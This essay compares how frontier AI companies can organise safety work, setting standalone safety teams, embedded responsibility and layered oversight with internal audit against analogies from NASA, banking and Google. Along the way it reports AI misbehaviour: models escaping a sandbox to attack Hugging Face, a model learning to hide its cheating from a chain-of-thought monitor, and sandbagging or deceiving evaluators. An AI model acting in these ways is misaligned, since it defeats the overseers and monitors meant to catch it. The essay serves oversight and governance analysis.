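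The reporting lines were also muddled. One official at the Johnson Space Center held four roles across the centre, the shuttle programme and headquarters, and had to assess his own activities independently. At the Kennedy Space Center, NASA had placed safety staff inside the directorate that prepared shuttles for flight. The investigators thought this made quality inspectors more likely to become too familiar with the work they were checking.

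Safety staff could therefore only approve the programme's analysis or argue against it in a meeting where the other side nearly always had more information and analysts. While Columbia was in orbit, the safety representatives in the relevant meetings were largely silent.

The investigators recommended an independent Technical Engineering Authority. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for the programme's schedule or costs. It would set technical standards, decide what counted as an anomaly, analyse hazards across the whole shuttle and independently verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. Only this authority could grant a waiver, which is permission to fly despite an unmet requirement.

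The shuttle programme had waivers for 3,233 of the 4,222 components that NASA listed as certain to destroy the shuttle and kill its crew if they failed. More than a third of those waivers had not been reviewed in ten years. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," said Stephen Turcotte, a member of the investigation board (Warwick, FlightGlobal).

The investigators compared NASA with organisations that had better records. The US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, Naval Reactors, had operated for more than 5,500 reactor-years without an accident. The Aerospace Corporation, which independently verifies launches for the US Air Force, was free of schedule and cost pressures. Air Force launches had a failure rate of 2.9%, against 14.6% for commercial ones. These comparisons favour independent safety bodies, but they are fairly weak evidence because the organisations also differed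 in their technology, budgets and training. The investigators also chose these organisations because they were successful, and did not look for independent safety bodies that had failed.

The Columbia case also supports separate safety teams less strongly than their advocates sometimes suggest. The people who worried about the foam were mostly engineers, who asked for images of the damage. Managers refused, so the engineers had to argue that the shuttle might be in danger without the pictures that could have shown it. Their close knowledge of the hardware helped them see the problem, but they would have had a better chance of getting the images if they had been independent of the programme.

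The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA had cut system safety engineering off from mainstream engineering, leaving it too weak to influence design. The board also praised Naval Reactors for making safety the job of the engineers who own the technical requirements, instead of leaving it to a separate oversight body. It wanted independence from schedules and budgets for people who understood the engineering and had authority over it, a description that doesn't fit a team of reviewers who only write memos.

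### Banks with stronger risk officers

An accident investigation examines one disaster in great depth, while research on banks covers many companies with a few crude measurements.

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 listed US bank holding companies, which held 78% of the country's banking assets at the end of 2007. They scored each bank's risk management on six measures. Four were about the chief risk officer: whether the bank had one, whether that person was an executive, whether they were among the five best-paid executives, and how their pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two were about the board's risk committee: whether it included an independent director with financial experience, and whether it met more often than average.

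They then compared these scores with tail risk, defined as the average loss on a bank's shares over the worst 5% of trading days in a year. Banks with stronger risk management before the financial crisis did better during it. A score one standard deviation higher went with 10.64% lower tail risk in 2007 and 2008. From 1995 to 2010, it went with tail risk that was 5.4% to 13.2% lower, depending on the statistical method. The average loss on those worst days was 4.7%, so the longer-run result is equivalent to a loss of roughly 4.1% to 4.4%, a useful but modest improvement.

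The risk officer may not be the cause of the lower risk, because a cautious bank may both take fewer risks and appoint a powerful risk officer. Ellul and Yerramilli found some support for this explanation. Banks that did badly in Russia's 1998 financial crisis didn't strengthen their risk management more than other banks afterwards, which suggests that a bank's attitude to risk is fairly fixed. But the link with tail risk held when they compared each bank with itself over time, and when they predicted its risk management score from changes at other banks of a similar size. They concluded that changing attitudes to risk could not fully explain the results. They also warned against generalising from the size of the effects during the 2007–08 crisis.

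Their index also doesn't measure whom the risk officer reports to. When they tested its parts separately, lower tail risk during the crisis was associated mainly with the quality of the board's oversight and less with the officer's relative pay. By 2008 every bank in the sample had a chief risk officer, so creating the position was not enough to protect a bank.

In *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) compared the performance of up to 372 US banks during the 2007–2008 crisis. Banks whose risk officers reported directly to the board had significantly better share returns and returns on equity than banks whose officers reported to the chief executive or someone else. Conventional measures of good governance, such as board independence, mostly had either no significant link with performance or a negative one.

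This is closer to the question facing AI companies, because a company can change its reporting lines. But it is still a correlation from a single crisis, and boards that ask to hear directly from the risk officer may differ from other boards in many ways. A bank can also protect its shareholders well without being equally careful about everyone else.

### How far spaceflight and banking resemble AI development

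Managers at an AI company under pressure to release a model have a schedule to keep and a record of past launches that makes the next one look safe, as managers of the space shuttle programme did. The shuttle had survived foam strikes for 22 years, and NASA came to treat them as a maintenance problem. An AI developer could similarly get used to worrying model behaviour that has not yet hurt anyone.

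But NASA's proposed authority would have controlled a large body of written engineering requirements. AI developers have safety frameworks and thresholds, but they know much less about which properties of a model would make it safe. An independent authority can refuse to waive a requirement only if someone has already written the right one. Naval reactors also change slowly, while frontier developers may release several models a year, so a separate team has much less time to learn how each one works.

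Banks are more like AI companies commercially. Bank employees can earn bonuses from bets that usually make money but occasionally cause huge losses, and an AI company can earn revenue from an early release that carries a small chance of serious harm. But banks can measure many of their losses in money, and their share prices react every trading day. An AI catastrophe might happen once or never, and most of the harm could fall on people with no connection to the company. Discussing Aebi and colleagues' paper at a conference, Kirschenmann (2011) noted that risk management should play a special role in financial firms. A result from banking therefore may not carry over to a software company, even one that takes large risks.

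Together, these sources support giving safety staff independent funding and access to the board. They offer much less support for a particular organisation chart, and none of them estimates how much safer such a team would make an AI model.

### Arriving late and working as outsiders

The most practical objection is that a separate team may get involved only after the builders have made the important decisions. A review just before public release would miss problems like those of OpenAI's long-running model, which misbehaved while employees were using it. Supporters can reply that an independent team can start early. The Aerospace Corporation starts its review when engineers are setting design requirements and continues until after the flight. An AI company could likewise involve its safety team when it plans a training run. But the team would need a right to take part, because builders who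 could choose whether to invite it would probably stop doing so when they were busiest.

Separate teams may also lack technical access. Google's testers raised this concern when the company decided to move them out of DeepMind. In spaceflight, the proposed remedy is to give assessors their own equipment and make sure that reports reach them automatically. The Aerospace Corporation has its own laboratories, and the Columbia investigators wanted the new authority to own NASA's hazard reporting systems. An AI company could similarly give its safety team direct access to models, training records and monitoring alerts, and enough computing power to run its own tests. This would not replace everything that people learn from working beside engineers, who often mention a strange result over lunch well before anyone writes it down.

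Builders may also come to see the safety team as outsiders who slow them down and don't understand the work. Naval Reactors deals with part of this problem by regularly moving key headquarters staff into field positions to keep them familiar with operations. An AI company could rotate assessors through its research teams, but this would make them somewhat less independent, since they might soon have to judge former teammates' work.

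Supporters would add that some friction is useful, because a reviewer everyone finds agreeable may not be asking hard enough questions. But a separate team can't make a company careful by itself. When Jan Leike resigned as co-leader of Superalignment, he told all of OpenAI's staff that he believed they could "ship" the cultural change the company needed (Goldman, 2024).

### The computing power promised to Superalignment

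A separate team also depends on other people for resources, and the scarcest resource in AI research is often computing power. OpenAI promised its Superalignment team 20% of its computing power over four years. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reported that the team never received what it was promised, citing unnamed people familiar with its work. According to Quartz's summary of that report, OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for graphics processors, the chips used to train and run AI models, and its allocation never came close to 20%. OpenAI did not immediately respond to Quartz's request for comment.

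A later New Yorker investigation, summarised by Tech Brew, put the team's share at around 1% to 2%, on the company's oldest hardware. Leike complained publicly, in more general terms, that the company had given the team too few resources and too little say over its work, as Palazzolo reported in *What Altman Will Do to Make OpenAI Live Up to Its Name*. BTW Media quotes Leike as saying he had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about its "core priorities" for quite some time.

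The headline figures don't measure the shortfall precisely, because OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, and that amount would become a smaller share of the total as the company acquired more chips. If its computing power had doubled, the promised amount would have been a tenth of the new total, which is still much more than 1% or 2%. OpenAI might also have meant to provide most of the computing power towards the end of the four years, in which case a small allocation in the first ten months would not necessarily have broken the promise. But that doesn't explain why leaders would repeatedly refuse a new team's requests, and OpenAI dissolved the team long before the four years were up.

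Superalignment was mainly a research programme, so its experience is weak evidence about whether a separate team can judge a release fairly. It is better evidence about whether such a team can get resources. The team had famous leaders and a public promise, but by these accounts other work still got priority. Critics of separate teams can reasonably argue that safety researchers inside the main model-building group would have had easier access to computing power.

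Supporters argue, as the Columbia investigators did about NASA, that a safety team needs a budget that the people it checks cannot cut. This would be harder to arrange in an AI company, because its money comes from investors and customers who are waiting for the next model, whereas NASA's headquarters could use public money. The board could set aside computing power for safety work and require regular reports on how much the team had used, but directors would have to defend that allocation when chips were short.

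Moving the researchers into the model-building group wouldn't necessarily protect their work either. They would still need the same chips as the next training run, and if they didn't get them, outsiders would be less likely to find out. Reporters could investigate Superalignment's allocation because OpenAI had named a team and promised it a specific share of its compute.

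## The case for making development teams responsible for safety

The people who choose a model's training data, rewards and tools determine much of how it will behave. Supporters of embedded responsibility want those people to be responsible for safety, with specialists working alongside them while they make those choices. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, made a version of this argument when the company merged its safety and research teams in July 2026, saying in a statement quoted by Engadget that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role in shaping key model, product and launch decisions".

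Shorter release cycles, which Chen mentioned in a memo to staff quoted by PYMNTS, are another reason to make development teams responsible for safety. If a separate safety team starts work only after the developers finish, shorter cycles force it to either delay every launch or check less.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has also defended integration. According to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*, which draws on the Financial Times report that OpenAI disputes, he said the restructuring would create "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development". In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded shortly before Astra's release, he said he wants OpenAI to treat safety, security, alignment and capability "all as requirements", with standards for each that rise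 together. He also said the first three were becoming "almost the bottleneck" to development. If he's right, even researchers who care only about capability have a reason to work on safety, because they can't get their next model without it.

Development teams also control resources that a safety team has to ask for. Brockman said that OpenAI had moved 25% of its production engineers to securing its own systems and used Astra to find and fix weaknesses in them. The Superalignment team, by contrast, reportedly struggled to get the chips OpenAI had promised it.

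Supporters can also point to developers who have held back their own work. During OpenAI's slowdown in August, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said he expected "confidence in safety to increasingly set the pace of AI development", according to thezvi. He said this after the Hugging Face attack, when slowing down was easier to justify.

### What a late reviewer cannot fix

Training data is the clearest example of a choice that is hard to reverse. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed documents related to biological threats from the data used to train models with 6.9 billion parameters. Filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of the subject and left their performance on unrelated tasks about the same. The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on the missing material, while safeguards added after the initial training were much easier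 to remove. A reviewer who first sees the finished model can't recommend this filtering without asking the company to train the model again.

Rewards can do damage that is harder to spot. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI studied a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. A second model read its chain of thought and flagged the cheating. When the researchers used those flags to penalise the model during training, it eventually learned to keep cheating without writing down its intention. A well-meaning engineer could introduce such a penalty in an afternoon. A later reviewer would see a clean-looking chain of thought and lack some of the evidence needed to find out what had gone wrong.

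Tool access can undo earlier precautions. O'Brien and colleagues found that models trained on filtered data could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, as a search tool might do. Connecting a model to search can therefore weaken the protection that filtering provides, and the person who connects it may work in a different team from the person who chose the data.

If a reviewer finds a problem late, the company can still train the model to refuse more requests, put filters around it or limit who may use it, as OpenAI did with Astra's most advanced hacking functions. But these measures leave the underlying model much as it was, and starting again becomes less attractive as training runs grow. Brockman told Stratechery that Astra was the first model OpenAI had trained on more than 100,000 graphics processors, and anyone asking to repeat a run of that size would need a very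 good reason.

The people who build a model can also watch problems develop. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* describes taking incremental steps while "measuring and testing continuously", and says that lessons from earlier models are useful but not definitive for later ones. This favours people who follow a model throughout training over people who test the finished model with tests designed for earlier ones.

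This is a good argument for involving safety staff early, but a much weaker one for changing whom they report to, which Chen's reorganisation also did. An independent team could join at the planning stage, as the Aerospace Corporation does with rocket launches. Supporters of embedding reasonably reply that builders can ignore an adviser who has no part in their targets. If the builders themselves have to answer for failures, they have a reason to ask for advice.

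Developers who know the technology well may still fail to ask the right question. After the attack on Hugging Face, Brockman admitted on his blog that OpenAI had underestimated how well its models could hack real systems, according to The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills*. When Stratechery's interviewer asked why OpenAI hadn't used its models to test its own sandbox sooner, Brockman replied that earlier models would have found much less, though he conceded that a couple of months earlier "could have also been the time". He added that in early 2026 some of OpenAI's best engineers had built a new sandbox designed to be as secure as cloud infrastructure allowed. So the builders had seen the danger coming and done serious work on it, but they misjudged how urgent it was, and in July their models still got out of a test environment.

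### Google's error budgets

Google's method for keeping its online services running is probably the closest engineering model for embedded responsibility. It addresses an old conflict between developers, who want to release new features, and operations staff, who want the service to stay up. In *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016), Betsy Beyer and colleagues at Google attribute roughly 70% of outages to changes in a live system. Operations staff can therefore reduce outages by obstructing releases, while developers can get features released by playing down the risk.

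Google's solution starts with an agreed reliability target below 100%. If a service has to be available 99.9% of the time over 30 days, it may be down for 0.1% of that period, or 43.2 minutes. This allowance is its error budget. A faulty release that takes the service down for 25 minutes leaves 18.2 minutes for the rest of the period. If another outage uses those up, feature releases stop until the service is back within its target. A sample policy in Google's *The Site Reliability Workbook* (2018) still allows urgent repairs and security fixes during the freeze.

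Developers now have their own reason to avoid outages, because a careless release today could block the one they want next week. They may test more thoroughly or try a change on a small share of users first. While plenty of the budget remains, the reliability staff also have little basis for blocking a release just because it makes them nervous.

Supporters of embedding sometimes omit that Google's reliability engineers belong to a separate organisation with its own managers. The engineers share an incentive with the developers but don't work for them, and they can hand an unreliable service back to the developers to run. The 2016 book also recommends having a neutral party, the monitoring system, measure how much of the error budget is left, so that developers don't assess their own services.

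The book supports Chen's argument about timing better. Google's reliability engineers first reviewed services after they were built, and later joined some projects at the design stage, when changes were easier to make.

Error budgets work because small failures are common, easy to count and tolerable. AI catastrophes would be none of these. If each release carried a one-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe, a developer would still have about a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 releases without one. It would therefore need roughly 3,000 clean releases to show with 95% confidence that the risk was lower than one in 1,000. At 20 releases a year, that would take 150 years, and the calculation unrealistically assumes that every model is equally dangerous. Builders can therefore learn very little from a year without a disaster about whether they have been careful.

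A company also could not sensibly allow its developers a set number of catastrophes and halt releases once they reached it, because halting the next release would be a poor remedy for a catastrophe that had already happened.

A developer could instead count warning signs, such as sandbox escapes or successful jailbreaks, and stop work when there were too many. OpenAI did something similar in August 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, when it required its strictest security safeguards for all work involving Astra or cyber models. A significant number of workloads remained paused until staff had moved them to environments that met the new standard. Researchers could restart their experiments by finishing the security work, so the pause gave them the same kind of incentive as an exhausted error budget. But OpenAI set its standard after an attack, whereas an error budget is agreed before anyone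 knows whose launch it will delay.

Warning signs are also easier to miss than outages. Users notice when a website is down, but a sandbox escape may go unrecorded without good monitoring, so a team that cut its monitoring could appear to have a safer model.

### Studies of responsible-AI staff

Technology companies have employed people to work on responsible AI for years, mostly on problems such as bias, privacy and misuse. Researchers have interviewed some of these employees about what happens when a company asks product teams to take these problems seriously.

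Bogdana Rakova and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners from 19 organisations for *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2021). Many described responsible-AI work that started only when the press or a customer complained. Some did this work on top of their official jobs and got little credit for it under their companies' usual performance measures. When asked what would work better, practitioners described responsible-AI work built into the whole product development process, with goals and rewards to match. Participants in the study's workshop also stressed the importance of being able to veto a system.

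Chen and Brockman propose something close to the early involvement the practitioners wanted. Their public explanations don't include the veto, and the practitioners evidently didn't think early involvement would be enough without it.

For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics in Technology Companies* (2023), Sanna Ali and colleagues interviewed 25 people working on AI ethics. The interviewees were supposed to get ethics into product development but had trouble doing so at companies organised around launches. Product teams had numerical goals, and ethical problems were hard to express as numbers. The measurable work came first, as economists' models of divided effort would predict. Many of the ethics staff relied on personal persuasion and risked their careers when they raised a problem.

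Frequent reorganisations made this worse, because staff lost contact with colleagues who trusted them and had to earn the trust of new ones. OpenAI and Google should both worry about this after the summer of 2026, whatever the merits of their new structures.

Supporters of embedding can fairly say that Ali's interviewees were advisers to teams that were free to ignore them, and that real responsibility would make safety one of the builders' own goals. The study doesn't refute this, but it suggests that embedding would need a measure of safety that carries as much weight as a launch date, which is much harder to find for catastrophic risk than for website outages.

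Both studies rely on interviews with small groups of people about their own workplaces, and those frustrated with their work may be keener to take part. Neither compares similar companies with different structures, so they can't show which structure produces safer products. They also predate the current generation of AI agents. A frontier developer whose model has just attacked another company has stronger reasons to listen to its safety staff than a firm worried about a biased recommendation system. The interviews do show how easily a company can announce that product teams are responsible for something without changing how those teams spend their time.

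### When everyone is responsible

Critics of embedding say that people soon stop taking responsibility for safety when everyone shares it. David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus found something like this when they interviewed 27 AI engineers in companies, universities and open-source projects for *Dislocated accountabilities in the "AI supply chain"* (2023). Engineers build AI systems from components other people made, and pass their own work on to others. Many interviewees didn't think the questions in responsible-AI guidelines were theirs to answer, or didn't think they had the power to act on them.

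The July attack on Hugging Face shows how this could happen at a frontier developer. One group might measure how well a model can hack, another might build the sandbox, and a third might decide to run a test with reduced safeguards. Each could do its job well while assuming another had checked whether this model could break out of this sandbox.

Supporters reply that a company can make one person accountable for each risk and write down the conditions a launch must meet. OpenAI says it has done at least the first, with separate research leaders for different risks. This is better than telling 1,000 engineers that safety is part of everyone's job, because a director with a question about hacking knows whom to ask.

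Risks that don't fit clearly within one named owner's area are harder to assign. According to Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), the outlet understood that Dylan Scandinaro was no longer head of Preparedness and that this was the only change to the team. If so, OpenAI kept the specialists but removed the person whose main job was to look across their subjects.

Named owners also leave. Axios cited an unnamed source who saw OpenAI's recent executive departures as a long-overdue removal of underperforming leaders. Brockman told CNBC that OpenAI's departures only look unusual because outsiders scrutinise every one. Even if he's right, an owner who accepted a risk may leave within months, and a successor may not know why the risk seemed acceptable. Written launch criteria help because they stay in force after their author leaves.

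Rules help more when they are precise. A rule that a model needs "sufficient" safeguards leaves nearly everything to the judgement of the person applying it. That person has much less discretion if the rule requires monitors to catch a stated share of planted sabotage attempts, provided the person who wants to launch the model can't also choose the attempts.

Naming an owner makes it clear who is responsible, but it doesn't make that person impartial. An owner who also has to deliver the model on time will read an ambiguous test result with the launch date in mind. Because everyone will know whose decision it was, the owner may be more careful, or may be less willing to admit afterwards that it was wrong.

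## The case for combining both, with separate oversight and audit

The people who build a model know it best, but they also have the most to gain from releasing it. Companies in other industries face the same problem, and many deal with it by making the builders responsible for safety and employing other people to check them.

The usual template is the Institute of Internal Auditors' Three Lines Model, which divides the work among three groups, or lines. The people who make the product are responsible for its risks and have to reduce them. A separate risk function sets standards, offers expertise and challenges the builders' judgement. Both groups belong to management, while internal audit reports to the board and tells it whether they are doing their jobs.

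*Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Jonas Schuett, 2022) traces the three lines of defense model to the late 1990s or early 2000s and says it became much more popular after the 2007–08 financial crisis. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% of those familiar with the model said their organisation followed it.

The model's popularity is poor evidence that it works. Schuett found no high-quality studies of whether it reduces risk, and it failed to prevent several past scandals, perhaps because companies applied it badly. There is some evidence for internal audit on its own. A survey of 37 heads of audit at multinationals in Germany found that managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited ones, but an audit could make managers feel safer without reducing the risk. The studies of banks' chief risk officers cover only the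 risk function and report only correlations. So the case for combining all three groups in an AI company rests mostly on reasoning about incentives and information.

### Who would do what

In Schuett's proposal, responsibility among the builders starts with the researcher leading a project or the manager running a product, and goes up through middle managers to an executive such as the chief technology officer or chief scientist. He advises against splitting it between several executives, because each may then feel less responsible. The builders look for risks, estimate how serious they are and reduce them, for example by restricting who can use a model. They may not hand this work to the risk function, and they shouldn't be the only judges of whether their safeguards work.

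A chief risk officer would lead the risk function and answer for risk management as a whole. The officer's staff would write policies, supply knowledge the builders lack and question the builders' conclusions. They would not be allowed to take over making the model safe, because they would then be checking their own work. They would also need some distance from the people they challenge. The FCA, which regulates financial firms in Britain, says in its guidance that a chief risk officer should be "fully independent of a firm's individual business units" and have enough authority, stature and resources to do the job.

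Schuett argues against making a company's existing safety team its risk function, because technical safety, ethics and policy teams rarely see themselves as responsible for managing risk. He would rather use a risk management team and the legal and compliance staff. But he was writing in 2022, before OpenAI set up its Preparedness team. A team like that seems a better candidate than a legal department, which would struggle to tell whether a hacking test was any good.

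Safety teams that report to the head of research are harder to classify because they do some of the risk function's work but answer to the builders' managers, as OpenAI's safety teams have since July 2026. Financial firms have similar in-between teams, sometimes labelled "1.5" or "1B". FMSB's *3 Lines Model and Risk Register* (2023), from a finance industry standards body, warns that such teams can dilute or fragment responsibility and duplicate work. They can still be useful, as long as the company doesn't count them as its independent check.

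Internal auditors may read documents, interview staff, attend meetings and hire outsiders to attack a model's safeguards. They must not design the safeguards or run the releases that they will later examine, and they don't approve launches. Their influence comes from reporting to the board, which can order changes or replace the chief executive.

### Schuett's argument for internal audit

Most company directors work part time and rely on executives for information, and the executives may tell them what they want to hear. A chief risk officer tells the board how large the risks are, and the head of internal audit tells it how far to trust that account. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) argues that AI companies need internal audit because their methods for assessing risk are immature.

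Tests for dangerous capabilities can mislead a company. They may not cover the capability that matters, or their results may not hold outside the laboratory. Evaluators who helped build the model may play down a worrying score. A sufficiently capable model may also perform badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Auditors could find out what other developers test for, try to predict later results from earlier ones, and sit in on the meetings where staff interpret the scores. Auditors with the technical skill could also test whether the model tends to deceive its evaluators.

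Schuett also wants auditors to check whether a company follows its own safety framework. Because a pause in development is extremely expensive, staff have a strong incentive to conclude that their safeguards are good enough to avoid one. An auditor who reads only the completed forms could easily miss this, but might learn from interviews and meetings that nobody had seriously considered stopping.

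Employees could also bring concerns to auditors. Schuett imagines an engineer who thinks a model shows early signs of seeking power, and whose research lead threatens to fire them for speaking up. The engineer could go to internal audit, which could take the matter to the board without disclosing sensitive details outside the company. He admits that this isn't a typical job for auditors. It would also depend on employees trusting the auditors not to tell management who had complained.

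Schuett's example of a badly informed board is OpenAI's in 2023. Its directors, who reportedly felt that Sam Altman had withheld information, fired him and then had to resign after criticism inside the company and a public outcry. Schuett does not claim that internal audit would have prevented this. An auditor could have confirmed or corrected some of what the directors believed, but the dispute also involved trust and power.

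Internal audit would slow companies down. OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and further work before it released GPT-4 in 2023. Schuett thinks auditors would probably have found flaws in some of the methods, and repeating the assessments might have added weeks or months. He considers this delay good for society and possibly for the developer. A company that expected a rival to release a similar model in the meantime might disagree.

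When Schuett updated the article in 2024, public information suggested that no frontier developer had an internal audit function. Some may have created one since. The outside assessors who now work at OpenAI do something similar, but Schuett sees outsiders as a complement to internal auditors. Outsiders may lack context, companies may withhold sensitive material from them, and their audits usually cover a single point in time. Assessors who work on the premises for months should have more context and cover a longer period.

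### Setting up an audit team

Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) write in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that auditors could examine a model directly, checking whether dangerous-capability tests reflect its real behaviour and whether filters reliably block harmful answers. This gives the clearest view of the danger, but it requires scarce specialists, and the results quickly go out of date as people find new ways around the safeguards.

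Auditors could also examine the systems around a model, such as access controls, monitoring and incident response plans. Ordinary IT and security auditors already have many of the skills for this. This kind of audit is also the most relevant to containment failures like the one behind the July attack on Hugging Face.

The cheapest audits examine how the company makes decisions: who may approve a release, what the board hears and whether staff follow the process for raising concerns. Gomez and colleagues warn that such audits can look reassuring while the technical controls are failing. Before its 2017 data breach, Equifax, an American credit-reporting company, had documented risk registers and incident policies but hadn't patched known vulnerabilities, which attackers exploited.

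A company can staff the audits with its own employees, hire an outside firm, or combine the two. Employees know the company and can work inside its security systems, but outsiders may doubt their independence. An outside firm has auditing experience and looks more independent, but it knows less about the technology, and the company has to share sensitive information with it. Gomez and colleagues think the most flexible arrangement is to employ a chief audit executive who brings in specialists when needed. Auditors recruited from a company's safety teams would need a cooling-off period before examining safeguards they had recently helped design.

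A company can change this arrangement later. Monzo, a British online bank, outsourced all its internal audit in 2018, then combined outsourced and in-house auditing, and had brought most of the work in-house by 2024.

How much auditors can conclude depends on what they are allowed to see. With only policies and organisation charts, they can describe how a company intends to behave. With written procedures and system documents, they can judge whether its controls are well designed. They need interviews and incident records to find out whether people follow the procedures. To check a model or its monitoring directly, they may need logs, code and even the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. Anyone who stole the weights could run the model without its safeguards, so giving auditors access to them creates a security risk.

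Companies can reduce this risk without refusing access altogether. OpenAI gave Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, access to the internal chains of thought of two models for a limited time and at a limited rate. Gomez and colleagues also suggest secure rooms and closer monitoring of auditors' sessions. If a company still won't provide the evidence, its auditors should tell the board that they can offer only limited assurance.

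Internal audits are also slow compared with release schedules. Companies typically audit high-risk areas once a year, but frontier developers make major releases roughly every 110 days. More frequent audits would take more time from the engineers and safety staff who have to answer the auditors' questions. Even a rapid review of an urgent problem takes six to eight weeks. Automated checks can run continuously, but someone has to check the automation. Internal audit is therefore better at finding a weakness in how a company handles releases than at catching a problem in next week's release.

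Gomez and colleagues propose a design and describe its trade-offs, but they don't report on any frontier developer that has tried it. They also say it is still unclear which staffing arrangement works best.

### The EU's Code of Practice

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, contains a similar division of labour. The Code is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the EU's AI Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the Code's safety and security chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models.

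Companies that sign the Safety & Security Chapter of the Code of Practice commit to defining who is responsible for severe risks "across all levels of the organisation", according to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, an unofficial online version. The chapter divides this responsibility into four parts.

Ownership of the risk goes to the executives who run the activities that create it, such as the head of research or product, and through them to the managers of particular projects. At least one other executive, who must not be responsible for those activities, handles support and monitoring, including risk assessments. A board committee or another independent body oversees the whole process. Someone such as a head of internal audit provides assurance to the board, with help from outsiders where appropriate. Small companies may follow simpler rules.

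The Code thus supports both sides of the argument about embedding. As OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen is the kind of executive who should own the risk, but for the same reason he couldn't be the executive who monitors it. It seems Amelia Glaese couldn't be either, because her job covers both research and safety. OpenAI may have given the monitoring role to someone else. Anthropic would have had a similar problem in 2025 if it had relied on its responsible scaling officer to monitor risk, because he was also its chief science officer.

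A company that makes these four assignments, as appropriate for the risks of its models, is presumed to have allocated responsibility properly. Another company could try to justify a different arrangement.

Signatories also commit to giving enough staff, money, information and computing power to the people responsible. If the Code had existed in 2023, OpenAI's board would have had a reason to ask what happened to the computing power promised to the Superalignment team. Signatories also agree to assess at least once a year whether their safety framework is adequate and whether they have followed it, which would give an internal auditor an obvious starting point.

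Under the Code, a company may proceed with a model only if it determines that the risks are acceptable. But the company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, and the monitoring executive doesn't automatically get a veto. How much the commitments matter will depend partly on enforcement.

### A late result on a hacking test

Suppose a developer plans to release a model in nine days. The company tests the model's hacking ability on 40 simulated break-ins. An earlier version succeeded at 6, but after a final round of training, the model succeeds at 23. The company's safety framework requires stronger safeguards before release if a model succeeds at more than 20.

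Someone soon notices that the testers gave the new version twice as long for each break-in. The extra time might explain the jump, or the final training might have made the model better at hacking. Thorough new tests would take two weeks and delay the launch by at least five days.

If a standalone team runs the test, it learns the result first, but only if the builders have sent it the new version, which they might not have done if the team had already approved the earlier one. The team doesn't know what changed in the final training, so it has to ask. It then writes a memo recommending a delay, and senior management decides unless the team has a veto.

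With embedded responsibility, the builders test every version and learn the result the same afternoon. They know what changed and can quickly switch back to the earlier version, which might save the launch date. But the manager who can delay the launch is also responsible for delivering it on time. That manager can conveniently attribute the result to the longer time limit, and the only follow-up may be a sentence in the launch checklist.

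Under layered oversight, the result goes automatically to the builders and the risk function. The builders suggest that the longer time limit caused it, so the risk function asks them to rerun the earlier version with that limit, which takes a day. Suppose the earlier version now succeeds at 22 break-ins. Then the builders were right that the final training made little difference. But both versions are above the threshold, so the original test underestimated the model's ability, and switching back wouldn't solve the problem.

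| | Standalone safety team | Embedded safety responsibility | Layered oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who learns first | The safety team, if it receives the new version | The builders | The builders and the risk function |
| Who can delay the launch | Senior management, or the safety team if it has a veto | The manager responsible for the launch | The launch manager or more senior management, or the risk function if it has a veto |
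| What record remains | The team's memo and management's decision | The test log and the builders' explanation | The result, the explanation, the risk function's challenge and the decision, for auditors to examine later |

Internal auditors would do nothing during these nine days, because even their fastest review takes weeks. Months later, they could check whether other late results had reached the risk function and whether the company had fixed its time limits. If they found that builders had explained away five similar results, the board would learn of a pattern it could not have seen from any single launch.

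The layered arrangement does well in this example partly because it is set up to receive results automatically. A standalone team with the same access and a veto might do equally well before launch, and a conscientious builder might think of rerunning the earlier version without being asked. A risk function without a veto could also do everything right and still be overruled by an executive who wanted to launch on time.

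### Duplication, capture and shared blame

Critics say combining both duplicates work. Builders may run a test, the risk function may repeat it, and auditors may ask both to explain it. A board that receives separate reports from each can suffer from what auditors call assurance fatigue. Schuett accepts that overlap can be wasteful, but for catastrophic risks he would rather have too much checking than a gap. Companies can also coordinate the checks and combine the reports.

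Overlap is most useful when the second check differs from the first. If the risk function had repeated the hacking test with the original time limit, it would have made the same mistake with more confidence. Schuett mentions a better approach, in which a separate team tests a model before release using prompts its developers have never seen.

Management may also capture the auditors. Executives can influence an audit team informally even if it officially reports to the board, and Schuett notes that auditors in other industries have a reputation for arriving late and siding with management. He suggests outside auditors and independent groups of testers as a further check. But an outside firm may want to keep its client happy, especially if it also sells the client consulting services. Reporting to the board doesn't help much if the directors are unwilling to confront the chief executive.

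Builders may relax because they expect someone else to catch their mistakes. Schuett quotes an old complaint about the model: "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". The reply is that the builders still own the risk, and a named executive answers for it. That should help if the executive faces consequences when the risk function finds a serious problem the builders missed. If the builders just fix the problem and launch on schedule, they have little reason to look harder next time.

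Staff in the risk function can become complacent too, because they may not realise that they see only what the builders choose to show them. Sending them test results automatically would help, but builders would still decide which tests to run during training and which odd behaviour to mention.

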